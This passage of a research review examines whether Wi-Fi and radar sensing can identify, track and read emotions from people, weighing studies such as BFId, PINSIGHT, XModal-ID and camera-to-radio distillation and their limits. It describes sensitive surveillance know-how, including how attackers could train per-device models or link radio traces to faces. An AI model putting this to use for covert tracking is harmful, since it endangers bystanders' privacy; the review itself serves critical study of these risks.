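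The lack of known cases is only weak reassurance, because a receiver that transmits nothing leaves no record on the victim's router, and police would have little reason to look for one after a burglary. But the difficulty of detecting this surveillance is not evidence that anyone is doing it. Internet providers can already collect movement data openly. Comcast's terms allow it to disclose motion records in a law-enforcement investigation, so the first confirmed state use could begin with a request to a provider rather than with a receiver outside someone's home.

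## The case that laboratory results overstate the danger

Sceptics accept that radio can detect people but doubt the claims that it can recognise individuals. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which a handful of cooperative volunteers walk one at a time along a set path in one room, and software matches each walk to one of the volunteers. In a street, thousands of people pass in different shoes and coats, often side by side, and the system has no data on most of them, so one that scores 99% in the laboratory could still be useless there.

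Todt and colleagues share much of this criticism. They list 24 earlier systems that identified people from CSI. Half were tested with 14 or fewer volunteers, and only one with more than 50. They consider groups this small unrealistic for a technology that developers propose for smart cities, and argue that a convincing test needs more than a hundred people.

### How small tests produce high scores

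Random guessing is right 17% of the time among six people but only 0.6% of the time among 161. A larger group is also more likely to include people who walk alike. To see how much this matters, Todt and colleagues rebuilt three earlier methods and ran them on their own recordings. Small samples had overstated the accuracy of one method, FreeSense, but not of another, LW-WiID. FreeSense, whose developers had reported 88.9% accuracy with six people, was 69.1% accurate with six and did much worse with larger groups. LW-WiID, reported to be 99.7% accurate with 50 people, reached 100% with 50 and still performed very well with 170.

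The way researchers divide their recordings into training and test data can matter as much as the number of people. Avola, Bernardini and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer-Based Person Identification via Wi-Fi CSI Amplitude and Phase Perturbations*, reported 99.82% accuracy for six people standing still between two cheap radios. Each person faced six directions in turn, holding each pose for two and a half minutes. The researchers trained the software on the first 105 seconds of each pose and tested it on the last 30. Somebody who stays on the same spot in the same clothes disturbs the signal in much the same way throughout, so the result doesn't show that the system would recognise them if they left and came back.

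*WhoFi* (Avola, Emam and colleagues, 2025) reports a somewhat harder test on NTU-Fi, a public dataset in which 14 people each took 60 short walks through one test area, wearing a T-shirt, a T-shirt and coat, or both with a backpack. The software's first choice was the right person in 95.5% of cases (its rank-1 accuracy). It scored 88.4% on a stricter measure that also counts how highly the person's other recordings rank. The changes of clothing make this better evidence than the test with people standing still. But the software had only 14 people to choose from, all recorded in one place, and everyone it was tested on was already in its gallery of known subjects, so the test didn't show whether it could detect a stranger.

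### The Karlsruhe experiment

The objection that samples are too small does not apply to BFId, which Todt and colleagues developed at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. In November 2024 they recruited 197 people from a local student panel and paid each €15 to walk back and forth through a Wi-Fi field. Technical faults spoiled some recordings, leaving usable BFI from 161 people and usable CSI from 170.

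The team recorded both kinds of data at once from four viewpoints, each with its own receiving antennas. At viewpoint 1, the line from the router to the antennas ran parallel to the walking path. At viewpoints 2 and 3 it crossed the path, with the antennas 2.1 metres up at viewpoint 2 and at about hip height at viewpoint 3. Viewpoint 4 was in the neighbouring room, and nobody walked through its line to the router. Everyone walked normally 20 times in each direction. They then walked 10 times in each direction with a backpack, with a crate of bottles, through a turnstile, and fast.

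The team kept the software simple to show what an attacker without expertise in radio could do. They used a recurrent neural network, which reads measurements one at a time and retains information from earlier ones. A typical walk produced 40 BFI reports, each with 740 angles. The team put the numbers on a common scale but did not otherwise clean them. They trained the network on 80% of the walks, tested it on the other 20%, and repeated this with five different splits.

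The network identified people correctly 99.5% of the time with BFI and 82.4% of the time with CSI. The team had expected CSI to do better, because BFI is compressed CSI. They suggest that the compression removes noise, and that BFI's finer spatial detail outweighs its lower sampling rate.

The comparison was not quite even, however. The team kept only the CSI readings that covered 53 subcarriers, which gave the network 212 numbers at a time instead of 740. LW-WiID, designed for CSI, also did better than the simple network on the same CSI recordings. The gap between 99.5% and 82.4% therefore depends partly on the software and doesn't prove that BFI reveals more about a person than CSI can.

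The team also made the task harder in several ways:

| Test | BFI | CSI |
|---|---|---|
| Training on normal walks, testing with a backpack or crate | Still reliable | 50–60% |
| Training on normal walks, testing on fast walks or the turnstile | Slightly lower, still reliable | About 10% |
| Training on 20% of the walks instead of 80% | Over 90% | 28% |
| Training at viewpoint 1, testing at another | Under 5% | Under 5% |
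| Training at viewpoint 3, testing at viewpoint 2 | Just over 25% | Under 5% |

When the team trained and tested at the same viewpoint, beamforming feedback information (BFI) worked well at all four viewpoints, with only a slight drop in accuracy in the neighbouring room. It also remained accurate when they discarded many of the BFI reports.

### What the 99.5% leaves out

Each person's recordings came from a single visit of up to an hour. The network trained on about 32 of each person's 40 normal walks and was tested on the other 8, so it usually had to recognise somebody recorded minutes earlier, in the same shoes and with the antennas in the same places. Over several weeks, people change their shoes, hurt a knee or carry a child, and furniture gets moved. Todt and colleagues list long-term robustness as an open question.

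When each person is recorded in a single visit, software may also identify people by when they were recorded, because the equipment or the room can change slightly during the day. *ARGUS* (Bhatia, Kocheta and colleagues, 2026) reports a possible sign of this in another dataset, in which 154 people stood, sat or moved slightly in a small room with the equipment about a metre away. The system identified the right person in 84.85% of 60-second recordings. When it used single six-second windows, 61.9% of its mistakes were to pick the participant numbered just before or just after the right one, compared with 1.3% expected by chance. The cause could be the order of recording or some similarity between participants with adjacent numbers, and the paper recommends shuffling the order in future tests.

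Todt and colleagues checked for this problem in their own data. They had recorded the empty room for 45 seconds before each participant came in, and they ran the trained network on these recordings. If it had learned to recognise the session, it should have picked the participant who came just before or just after the recording. Its top two guesses included a correct answer only 2.34% of the time. Random guessing would score about 1.2% to 2.5%, depending on whether one or both neighbours count as correct.

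The empty-room check makes it unlikely that the network was recognising the state of the room. It can't rule out other things specific to the day, such as clothes and shoes, because an empty room contains neither. A network that had partly learned to recognise someone by the stiffness of their jacket would also fail to name anyone from an empty room, but it would do worse when that person came back in a different jacket.

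The participants had to avoid baggy clothes, skirts, dresses and heels so that their legs were easy to observe. This probably helped the network, but it also made its task harder by making people look more alike. The participants' average age was 23, and a group of young students is probably harder to tell apart by gait than a mixture of children, commuters and people with walking sticks. But someone whose walk changes from day to day because of illness may be harder to recognise than a healthy student.

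The drop in accuracy between viewpoints matters most for an attacker who relies on visitors' phones. Viewpoints 2 and 3 differed only in height, by roughly a metre, but BFI's accuracy fell from nearly perfect to about a quarter between them. A phone moves further than that whenever its owner gets up. A smart television or printer stays in place, so an attacker could train a separate model for each one. The risk in a home or café therefore depends more on its fixed equipment than on the number of phones connected to its network.

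Todt and colleagues tested their attack under much more favorable conditions than a street would offer. People walked one at a time along a fixed path, the equipment never moved, and the researchers sent each client 200 megabits per second of artificial traffic to make the router request as many reports as possible. Ordinary traffic may produce fewer reports, but this is probably the least important difference, because accuracy held up well when reports were removed. The researchers describe their result as a lower bound on the risk because a more sophisticated neural network might do better. That is fair for the software, but it doesn't account for the favorable test conditions.

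No one appears to have independently repeated BFId with new volunteers. Researchers can get its recordings on request and check the analysis, but testing how well the network recognises people on another day would require new recordings.

### Strangers

BFId is an example of closed-set identification, in which the software chooses among people already in its training data and cannot answer "none of these". Its last step, called softmax, makes this unavoidable. The network gives each known person i a score zᵢ and converts the scores into probabilities:

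pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The network assigns probabilities only to the people it was trained to recognize, and these always add up to 1. If a stranger walks past, the network therefore identifies them as whichever of those people has the highest probability. Open-set identification adds the option of rejecting somebody, usually by ignoring any match below a chosen level of confidence. Todt and colleagues acknowledge that their design could not test open-set identification.

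Bhatia and colleagues tested whether their system's confidence could separate known people from strangers. They withheld 31 of their 154 participants and retrained the system on the other 123. Given one recording of a known person and one of a stranger, the system was more confident about the known person roughly 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They conclude that the system is too weak to verify identity on its own and is better at producing a shortlist. When everyone was known, the right name was among its top five 99.26% of the time.

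*Why Commodity WiFi Sensors Fail at Multi-Person Gait Identification* (Custance, Khan and Parkinson, 2026) describes an earlier system that did somewhat better. Its developers recorded 25 people walking and adjusted the system until it accepted wrong matches and rejected right ones at the same rate, 10.8%. If a café used such a system to look for one protester among 1,000 passers-by, it would have an 89% chance of flagging the protester. It would also flag about 108 other people, so fewer than one alert in a hundred would be right. A stricter setting would produce fewer false alarms but miss the protester more often.

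This supports the sceptics' doubts about mass identification, but a system that recognises people badly can still harm bystanders. An oppressive state might detain all 109 people, or compare them with CCTV footage to narrow the list.

The objection is also much weaker inside a home. Four people may account for nearly all the movement in a household, so a test with six volunteers and no strangers is fairly realistic. A controlling partner who wants to know which family member went out at night needs a system that can tell four people apart, and may have months of recordings to train it. A closed-set system would misidentify a guest, recording the guest's movements under the name of somebody who lives there.

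### New rooms and moved equipment

Software trained in one room may learn the room's reflections along with the person. Bhatia and colleagues tested this with WiMANS, a public dataset of three-second recordings made in three rooms. Each recording includes up to five people from the same group of six. When the system was trained in two rooms and tested in the third, it identified exactly the right set of people in only 14% to 28% of recordings.

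Adding 15 labelled recordings from the new room raised this to between 31% and 36%, and adding 376 raised it to between 82% and 93%. Whether the limit protects anyone therefore depends on the attacker. A thief who trains a system at home would probably fail when using it in a stranger's house, but a café owner can train it in the café if there is another way to label the recordings, such as the customers' phone identifiers.

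Accuracy also depends on the walking path. *XGait* (2026), a dataset for tracking and identifying people indoors, includes tests on paths that the software had not trained on. The accuracy of Wi-Fi recognition dropped sharply on these paths, while sound-based sensing lost less. Larger training sets may help. *Scale What Counts, Mask What Matters* (2025) pooled 1.3 million CSI samples from 14 datasets to study this, but it says moving to new conditions has "always been a pain point" for Wi-Fi sensing.

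The most careful study of why systems fail in new conditions is *PINSIGHT* (Kortz, Paar and colleagues, 2026), which concerns typing rather than walking. It examfined an attack called WiKI-Eve, whose developers reported in 2023 that they could work out a six-digit phone PIN from beamforming feedback information (BFI) within 100 guesses in over 75% of cases, even when the room, user or phone was new to the system. Kortz, Paar and colleagues could not reproduce the attack from the published material, so they built a stronger version and tested it with a robot.

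A robotic arm with an artificial hand typed more than a million digits, mostly on one iPhone 13, while a laptop recorded the phone's BFI. Because the robot typed each digit the same way every time, any loss of accuracy had to come from the surroundings or the equipment. The main dataset covers 960 combinations of 16 rooms, five router positions, four Wi-Fi channels and three angles of a metal reflector.

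Kortz and colleagues split the channel into three parts:

H(t) = H_d(t) + H_e(t) + H_h(t)

The signal has one part that travels directly, one that bounces off the surroundings, and one that interacts with the hand. A new room changes the part that bounces off the surroundings, which software can learn to ignore. Moving the router changes the part that interacts with the hand, so the same finger movement produces a different pattern. In a room it had not been trained on, the attack found 88% of PINs within 100 guesses, better than WiKI-Eve's own figure. With the router in a position it had not been trained on, it found about 46%, although the positions were only 15 cm apart.

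Larger changes to the setup reduced the attack's success rate further. The attack was trained with the router 1.5 metres from the phone, and its success rate fell to 30% at 2 metres and 18% at 3 metres. On nine of 12 other phones tested, the rate was below 10%, and even on a second iPhone 13 it was only about 40%. A person walking close to the phone also disrupted the attack.

Kortz and colleagues conclude that earlier results overstate the threat, and that it is serious mainly where the equipment stays in place, as at a payment terminal. Their own test gave the attacker an unrealistic advantage, because a robot typed the PINs with perfect regularity and the software knew exactly when each key was pressed. Still, the attack found 46% of six-digit PINs within 100 guesses, whereas 100 random guesses would find only 0.01%.

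The same distinction helps to explain the results for walking. Moving BFId's antennas to another viewpoint changed how each step affected the signal, and accuracy collapsed. The distinction also explains why BeamLens, Zhang and colleagues' system for recognising activities, lost little accuracy in a room it had not trained in. The system subtracts the reflections from walls and furniture, which leaves mostly those from the body. This is good evidence that software can overcome a change of room, at least for telling activities apart. It may work less well for telling people apart, which depends on smaller differences.

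Some reports of success in new conditions need a closer look. In *Cross-Domain Inference for Human Localization*, Duschanek-Myers, Welsh and Neukirchen (2026) tested whether an ordinary smart device could locate people using only signal strength. They fed signal-strength readings to a model that another team had trained on channel state information (CSI), and report that the model can predict locations with about 80% confidence.

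That 80% is the model's score for its best guesses, not the share of guesses that were right. The test involved one person in one room, and the team compared the results with video but didn't report how far the predicted positions were from the real ones. With one way of processing the data, the model's confidence reached 65% when the room was empty, though with another, the scores for the empty and occupied room overlapped only slightly. The experiment is therefore evidence that the model can detect somebody's presence, but it provides little evidence that the model can locate them and none that it can recognise them.

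### Several people at once

When two people walk through a Wi-Fi field together, the software has to separate their reflections. Custance and colleagues tested this with ESP32 chips, which are common in smart-home devices, and ten volunteers, with one to ten people in the room at a time. They tried six mathematical methods of separating the signals, with accuracy between 39% and 56%. Because such different methods all did poorly, they blame the limited information from the hardware more than the software. In the ten-person scenario, nine people sat while one walked, so the tests were simpler than a crowd.

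With better equipment, Bhatia and colleagues correctly identified everyone present in 95.07% of recordings in the WiMANS dataset, with up to five people at once. The recordings used nine pairs of transmitting and receiving antennas, and the team analyzed phase as well as signal amplitude, while Custance and colleagues used amplitude alone. But WiMANS includes only six people, and the high accuracy depends on training and testing in the same room.

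The ESP32 results suggest that a cheap smart plug is unlikely to identify people in a crowded café today, but they don't show what future routers could do. *Beyond Sub-6 GHz* (Bhat, Karnaukh and colleagues, 2025) identified 20 people by gait with 91.2% accuracy, using only ten readings a second from commercial Wi-Fi equipment that works at millimetre wavelengths, which can separate movements more finely. If such equipment becomes common, some of the present failures may disappear. But the study tested a small group in one indoor space, so it leaves open the same questions about whether identification would work with strangers or on other days.

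### An experiment that could settle the question

A decisive test would record thousands of people on one day and again several weeks later, in whatever they happened to be wearing. The researchers would shuffle the order in which people arrived, let them walk in groups and along their own routes, and use several buildings. The routers would carry ordinary traffic. Phones and laptops would move about as usual, while televisions and printers stayed in place, to show how much an attacker depends on fixed equipment.

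Many of the people in the second round should be strangers, meaning people the system has no data on. If 1,000 strangers pass a sensor each day, a false match rate of one in a thousand produces about one false alarm a day. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than one in a thousand, researchers would need about 3,000 strangers to pass without a single false match. They would also have to set the confidence threshold before the test, because choosing it afterwards can make a weak system look good.

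In *SoK*, a review of the security of Wi-Fi biometrics, Braga, Rocha and colleagues (2025) criticise researchers for relying on average accuracy, seldom reporting how often a system accepts the wrong person or rejects the right one, and not examining the risk to each individual. An average of 60% could mean that everyone is recognised on three days out of five, or that 60% of people are recognised every day and the rest never. People with a distinctive limp might be in much greater danger than the average implies.

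If the system still recognised most people after several weeks and raised few false alarms, the fear of covert identification in public places would be well founded. If it worked only on the day of training, or only when its training data covered everyone in the building, the main risk would be to households and small workplaces, where an attacker can keep collecting new recordings of the same few people.

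Todt and colleagues want datasets with thousands of people, like those that exist for face recognition, but say that universities cannot collect them without help from industry. Companies that run motion sensing on millions of routers have the equipment, but they would still need volunteers who agree to be identified, because trying to identify passers-by without their knowledge would itself be the kind of surveillance being studied.

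## What camera data adds to radio sensing in training and in use

Radio datasets are small partly because they are hard to label. A person can mark the moment when somebody sits down in a video, but not in a Wi-Fi report of 740 angles. Developers therefore often film volunteers while recording them by radio. Some use the video only for training, while others keep the camera running and combine its data with the radio data, which engineers call fusion.

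A system that combines radio and cameras in use films the guests it senses, while a radio-only system never does, even if it was trained on video of other people.

### How a camera trains a radio system

The training usually takes four steps:

1. Developers put a camera and a radio receiver in the same room and synchronise them, so that each video frame matches a stretch of radio data.
2. Vision software marks each frame with the positions of the person's joints, the outline of the body or the name of the action.
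3. A neural network receives only the radio data and tries to reproduce those marks. After each attempt, the training program adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the error.
4. The developers remove the camera and the vision software, and the network works from radio alone.

RF-Pose, which researchers at MIT presented in 2018, is the best-known early example. It learned to find people's joints in radio reflections by matching the output of software that finds them in video. The researchers trained it only on people the camera could see, but it could then find the joints of people behind a wall, where the camera could not have supplied labels. This worked because a wall weakens the reflections from a body more than it changes their pattern. A year later, Person-in-WiFi learned from video to find both joints and body outlines in Wi-Fi signals.

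More recent systems use cameras mainly to save labour. *A Short Overview of Multi-Modal Wi-Fi Sensing* (Zhao, 2025) describes FallDewideo, which records with a camera and a Wi-Fi receiver together and uses a vision model to identify which recordings contain a fall. Zhao's own team built LoFi, which uses object-detection software to locate a person. Earlier projects needed expensive laser scanners for this or had volunteers follow preset routes.

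A radio system trained on labels from camera images also learns the errors in those labels. If the vision software tends to place a hidden elbow too close to the body, the radio network will learn to do the same. Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) point out in *M4Human* that most earlier radar datasets took their joint positions from cameras, and they call such labels "inevitably noisy". For their own dataset, they attached 37 markers to each volunteer and tracked the markers with a motion-capture system.

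### Distillation

A label such as "sitting down" leaves out a good deal of what the vision software has worked out, including how much the movement looked like squatting. Distillation passes on this extra information. A teacher network watches the video and gives a probability for every possible action, and a student network learns to give the same probabilities from the radio data. The training program reduces this quantity:

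L = −Σ_y P_T(y) log P_S(y)

P_T(y) and P_S(y) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to action y. L is smallest when the two agree. If the teacher gives 70% to sitting down, 25% to squatting and 5% to falling, the student learns that this recording is similar to a squat and unlike a fall. The student can also copy the teacher's internal features, which are the numbers a network computes before it produces its answer. According to Zhao, the fall detector XFall learned this way and performed very well in settings it had not trained in. Another system, AutoDLAR, copied both the probabilities and the features, and needed no human labels.

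*Soft Temporal Alignment Distillation for Camera-to-mmWave Radar Human Activity Recognition* (Yan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies distillation to radar. The teacher receives only joint coordinates, which other software has extracted from video. The student receives a radar point cloud, a set of reflecting points that each have a position, speed and intensity. The teacher and student are hard to match moment by moment because the teacher keeps a description of every time step, while the student condenses the recording into a few segments. Training therefore compares each segment with the teacher's whole sequence and gives the student a weighted average of the best-matching time steps.

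The gain was modest on MM-Fi, a public dataset in which 40 people perform 27 activities. Radar-only accuracy rose from 87.04% to 89.17%, which removes about one error in six. On the team's own office recordings, where the people in the test were new to the system, accuracy rose from 80.33% to 87.75%. The team adapted a network already trained on MM-Fi, so part of this larger gain may come from the additional data. In both cases, the radar could tell most activities apart without help from camera data.

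### What the radio system keeps

Training with camera data sets the network's weights to link patterns in the radio signal to body positions, and these links work without video. The weights also capture regularities of the human body, such as where a forearm can be relative to a shoulder, so the network can fill in a limb whose reflection was too weak to detect. The result is a guess based on the volunteers in the training data, and it may be wrong for someone who uses a wheelchair or has lost an arm.

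A radio system trained on detailed labels can infer more than its buyers expect. Fan and colleagues trained a radar-only network to produce a three-dimensional model of the body, including its shape. The network has to select a male or female template for the model, so it also estimates the person's gender.

Yan and colleagues call their radar "privacy-preserving", and a seller could truthfully advertise such a product as camera-free. The joint coordinates used in training leave out most of what would identify the volunteers. But distillation makes the radar better at recognizing what people are doing, so a bystander has less privacy than with the same radar before training.

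An internet provider could train a model on video and radio recordings of volunteers in a studio, then send the weights to millions of routers as a software update. The model would work less well in new rooms or after equipment was moved. Training inside the home would avoid much of this problem, and a camera there could label the radio recordings automatically. Comcast, which sells both cameras and radio sensors, has not announced anything of this kind.

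### Pictures made from Wi-Fi

In Wi-Fi imaging, photographs serve as the training labels. In 2021 Kato and colleagues described CSI2Image, which was trained on CSI and photographs taken at the same time. It used a generative adversarial network, in which one network generates pictures and another is trained to distinguish them from real photographs. This training favors pictures that look realistic, whether or not the radio measured what they show.

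Newer systems use diffusion models, the technology behind many image generators. These models start with a noisy picture and remove the noise in steps. In LatentCSI (Ramesh and Nishio, 2025), a small network converts CSI into the compressed form of an image that a ready-made diffusion model uses. The diffusion model then refines this, guided by a written description, and turns it into a picture. Changing the description can change how the person or the room looks while the CSI stays the same, so those details cannot have come from the radio.

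| Detail in the picture | Likely origin |
|---|---|
| Whether someone is there, their rough position and large movements | Radio measurement |
| Exact position of hands and feet | Radio measurement, completed from the poses in the training data |
| Walls, furniture and camera angle | Training photographs of the same room |
| Face, hair, skin and the colour of clothes | Image model, or a volunteer in the training photographs |

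The radio measurement is too blurred to show a face, and a better image model does not sharpen it. If the system was trained on photographs of only a few people, however, it may generate the face of whichever person best matches the signal. The resulting photographic image is a closed-set identification, meaning a choice among the people in the training data. It could be correct for a member of the household, but the system would give a stranger someone else's face.

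Researchers could test whether details in the picture come from the training data by replacing a poster in the room or having a volunteer change into a shirt of the same fabric in another colour. If the picture still showed the old poster and the old colour, those details did. Without such a test, a sharp picture is dangerous as evidence, because a police officer or a jealous partner could easily mistake an invented face for a recorded one.

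### Combining the sensors while they run

Fusion can happen at three points. In early fusion, a single network receives the raw data from both sensors. MaskFi, one of the systems in Zhao's review, treats CSI as a kind of image, cuts it into patches and feeds them to the network alongside patches of the video. In feature-level fusion, each sensor has its own network, which condenses the data into a list of features, and a further network combines the lists. Most of the recent Wi-Fi systems do this because video and radio data have such different formats. In decision-level fusion, the system produces a separate answer from each sensor's data and then combines the answers, for example by a weighted vote.

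Cameras show appearance and context, such as a face, a uniform, a knife in someone's hand or who someone is talking to. Radio measures distance and speed, works in the dark and can detect movement behind a sofa or a wall. Cameras lose more accuracy than radio in poor visibility. Fan and colleagues cite earlier tests in which darkness raised the error of a system using an ordinary camera by 42.8%, and smoke more than quadrupled the error of one using a depth camera, which measures distance.

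Cameras, like radio, can measure breathing and heartbeat. *CAST-Phys*, a 2025 dataset for recognising emotions at a distance, includes breathing and pulse signals that software extracted from video. A camera can detect the pulse because blood flow slightly changes the colour of the skin with each heartbeat. *A Wizard-of-Oz Shuttle as an Experimental Platform* describes a test vehicle that measures passengers' vital signs in several overlapping ways. Radar measures chest movement, a thermal camera measures the temperature of air at the nostrils, and ordinary cameras record both movement and skin colour. If one method fails because a passenger turns away or pulls up a scarf, another may still work.

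### How much the second sensor helps

Fan and colleagues provide a direct comparison in M4Human. They recorded 20 people performing 50 actions with an ordinary camera, a depth camera and a high-resolution radar, and used feature-level fusion to combine them. The table gives the average error, in millimetres, of the points on the surface of the reconstructed body:

| Test | Camera | Depth camera | Radar | Camera and radar | Depth camera and radar |
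|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar people and actions | 97.5 | 82.7 | 90.9 | 80.1 | 77.5 |
| New people | 149.7 | 127.1 | 135.1 | 112.5 | 115.9 |
| New actions | 116.7 | 123.2 | 143.1 | 108.7 | 120.0 |

With new people, the camera and radar together had an error 17% lower than the radar alone, which was the better of the two. That test involved only four people, so the exact figure could easily change. With new actions, the error was 7% lower than with the camera alone. Adding radar to the depth camera reduced the error less, by 9% with new people and under 3% with new actions, probably because a depth camera already measures distance.

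Fusion made some estimates worse. Adding radar to the camera raised the average error in estimating familiar people's joint angles from 7.4 to 8.9 degrees. Radar alone also located the same people's bodies slightly more accurately than radar and camera together. Weng, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Purify-then-Align*, call this kind of problem contamination, because a noisy sensor can spoil the information from a good one. They learn a weight for each sensor and rely less on those that contribute little. They then use the combined result to train a model for each sensor separately, so a system that fuses cameras and radio can also be used to train one that uses radio alone.

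The gain from fusion can be slight in activity recognition. In *MMSense*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) combined images, radar and laser scans from MM-Fi and recognised 87.66% of activities correctly, slightly less than a rival method at 88.16%. They suggest that images alone carry most of the useful information, which is plausible, but they tested this by removing parts of the software, not individual sensors. Yan and colleagues reached 89.17% with radar alone, but the two teams used different test procedures, so this does not show that fusion does worse than radar.

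Some smaller studies report nearly perfect accuracy. Yan and colleagues cite one that combined radar with a very low-resolution camera and recognised 15 activities with 98.74% accuracy, and another that used decision-level fusion and recognised eight activities with 99.3% accuracy. With so few activities, each sensor may have done well alone, leaving little for fusion to improve.

*Talk is Not Always Cheap* (2025) describes XRF55, a harder dataset in which 39 people perform 55 actions in front of Wi-Fi, radar, radio tags and a Kinect camera. X-Fi, a system that researchers have tested on both XRF55 and MM-Fi, is designed to work with whichever sensors are available, so it trains on random selections of them. Weng and colleagues criticise it because its performance depends heavily on how often each sensor appears in those selections. If a bystander covered the camera, such a system would be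 less accurate but would keep sensing by radio.

### Emotion recognition from faces, gestures and heartbeats

Emotions are harder to infer than gestures because a feeling is not visible in the way a raised arm is. *ZK-SenseLM* (Akgul, Eplik and colleagues, 2025) states that emotion studies demonstrate "the depth of inference possible when RF [radio] is fused with vision", but the reference it gives is an article about a Wi-Fi standard. The studies that tested combining radio and vision to infer emotion are small.

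*Emotion Recognition using Wireless Signals* (Zhao, Adib and Katabi, 2016), the best-known radio study, used radio alone. It introduced EQ-Radio, which infers emotion from breathing and from small variations in the time between heartbeats. Breathing moves the chest much further than the heart does, so EQ-Radio analyses acceleration instead of distance. For smooth, regular movements of a given size, acceleration grows with the square of the frequency. If breathing moves the chest 25 times as far as the heartbeat does, but the heart beats five times as often as the person breathes, the two signals become equally strong. EQ-Radio measured the time between beats with an average error of 3.2 milliseconds. The researchers found that errors of 40 to 50 milliseconds would have cut its accuracy at recognising emotions to 44%.

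Two later studies added a camera. *WiFE* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) used Wi-Fi to recognise gestures and video to recognise facial expressions. *Wireless Sensing Technology Combined with Facial Expression to Realize Multimodal Emotion Recognition* (Dang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) combined facial video with heartbeat and breathing measured by radar.

| Study | People | What the labels record | Radio alone | Face alone | Both |
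|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, four emotions | 12 | The volunteers' own reports after recalling memories | 72.3% | 39.5% | Not tested |
| Gu and colleagues, seven emotions | 10, of whom 3 in the test | The emotion the volunteers were acting | 66.48% | 66.67% | 79.05% |
| Dang and colleagues, four emotions | 15 | The volunteers' own reports after watching film clips | Not tested | Not tested | 74.25% |

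Only Gu and colleagues measured what fusion added. Fusion removed more than a third of the errors, a much larger gain than in most of the comparisons of body pose. The Wi-Fi result carried 40% of the vote, and four networks that analysed the face shared the rest. The combined system still recognised anger only 54.67% of the time and often mistook it for sadness. The volunteers, all aged 23 to 25, had chosen 35 film performances as templates and repeated each one five times. The system had not been trained on the three people in the test, but they acted from the same templates as the seven people in the training data. The experiment therefore shows that combining a camera with Wi-Fi improves the recognition of acted emotions.

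Zhao and colleagues came closer to real feelings, because their volunteers recalled happy, sad or angry memories and reported when they felt the emotion. Half had acting experience. Training the radio system separately on each person raised its accuracy from 72.3% to 87%. The face system was only 39.5% accurate, which suggests that the heartbeat contained information the face did not show. But the face system was a ready-made Microsoft product, while the radio system had trained on data from this experiment, so the comparison favours radio.

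EQ-Radio also needed a measurement of each person in a neutral mood on the same day, because sleep and coffee affect the heart. The volunteers sat alone and fairly still. A café owner would have difficulty getting such a baseline from a customer who had just hurried in.

Dang and colleagues' 74.25% is harder to interpret. They compare it with EQ-Radio's 72.3%, but the two studies tested different people watching different material, so the two-point difference doesn't show how much the camera adds. Their comparison also lists a face-only system from another study at 93.49%. They call their own figure person-independent, meaning that one model served all 15 volunteers. They don't say that they kept the people in the test out of the training data, as Zhao and colleagues did.

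*Remote Emotion Recognition Using Continuous-Wave Bio-Radar System* reports that a radar-only system told fear, happiness and a neutral state apart with 99.7% accuracy. The system can monitor people without their knowledge, which the paper presents as an advantage because they react more authentically, but for a bystander this is covert surveillance.

### Whether these systems detect feelings

Psychologists dispute the assumption behind all of these systems, that each emotion has its own outward signs. *Faking It Isn't Making It* (Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo, 2025) criticises treating facial expressions as direct readouts of feelings, and notes that research has traditionally relied on posed faces. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues, 2021) found that even actors portray the same emotion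 in varied ways. A system that has learned to classify one kind of scowl as anger will miss angry people who go quiet, and may flag somebody who is scowling in concentration.

A fast pulse is also hard to interpret, because it may come from fear, excitement or climbing stairs. *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions* reports that a meta-analysis by Siegel and colleagues could not confirm that emotions such as fear, sadness and disgust produce distinct patterns in the body. *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain* identifies a problem with the usual experiments. Researchers choose the emotions in advance, select films or music that separate them as clearly as possible, and then treat the software's success in telling them apart as evidence that the emotions have distinct signatures.

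*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, by contrast, analysed reactions to 2,185 videos in North America, Europe and Japan, and found that facial movements predicted the average experience of each video very well. Individuals varied a great deal, however. Faces might therefore help an advertiser judge whether an audience enjoyed a film, but they would be a poor guide to what one guest on a sofa feels.

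The system can cause harm even when it is wrong. An employer who believes that a sensor has detected anger may act on it, and an employee who was merely tired has no obvious way to prove otherwise. Matching results from two sensors would make the accusation look stronger, even if both had detected only a raised voice and a fast pulse.

### New facts or more reliable ones

Radar and cameras can each recognise much of what people do, and the evidence suggests that combining them mostly reduces errors in recognising posture and activity, rather than revealing facts that neither sensor could supply alone. The added reliability still matters to bystanders, because an inference that is wrong half the time may be useless to an observer until a second sensor corrects it. The emotion studies show at most the same effect. None tested whether a camera and a radio together could detect something that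 both missed separately, such as fear behind a practised smile.

Fusion provides new information when each sensor supplies a different part of it. *Non-contact Multimodal Indoor Human Monitoring Systems* (2023) describes a system in which a thermal camera counted and located one to five seated people while two radars measured their breathing and heart rates. The radars alone might show that somebody in the room had a racing heart. With an ordinary camera in place of the thermal one, an observer could also see who was in each chair, and so could tell which person's heart was racing.

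The same combination could track people after they leave the camera's view. A living-room camera can't record a guest who goes into the bathroom, but a radio sensor may still detect someone moving or breathing there. If the software links the two records correctly, the observer learns how long that guest stayed and whether they were moving, in a room where nobody would have accepted a camera.

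## Linking a radio trace to a person seen on camera

Once software matches a person on camera with a disturbance in the radio signal, the rest of the radio record also becomes a record of that person, including the parts from rooms without a camera. After a camera captures someone's face, a company that has stored a month of unnamed traces can also go back and put a name to every trace it recognises as that person's.

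Linkage is therefore the most serious effect of combining radio sensors with cameras, because once a radio trace is linked to a face, a name or a number plate, radio sensors can track an identified person outside any camera's view.

The simplest way to link a radio trace to a person on camera is by timing. Suppose a video doorbell shows a woman coming in at 19:02, and a radio sensor in the hall detects movement three seconds later. If nobody else is at home, the movement is hers, and the radio system can follow her from room to room, as Xiao and colleagues did with a single volunteer. The link is lost if she later passes somebody else in the kitchen and the system can no longer tell them apart. Timing also can't link recordings from different buildings or different weeks. That requires cross-modal matching, which means deciding from the recordings themselves whether a radio trace and a video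 show the same person.

### How XModal-ID turns a video into a Wi-Fi signal

Korany, Karanam and colleagues (2019) first demonstrated this through walls in *XModal-ID*. In their hypothetical example, police have footage of a robbery and suspect the robber is hiding in a house. Officers would place a Wi-Fi transmitter and receiver outside, wait for the person inside to walk around, and use the software to check whether that person is the one in the footage.

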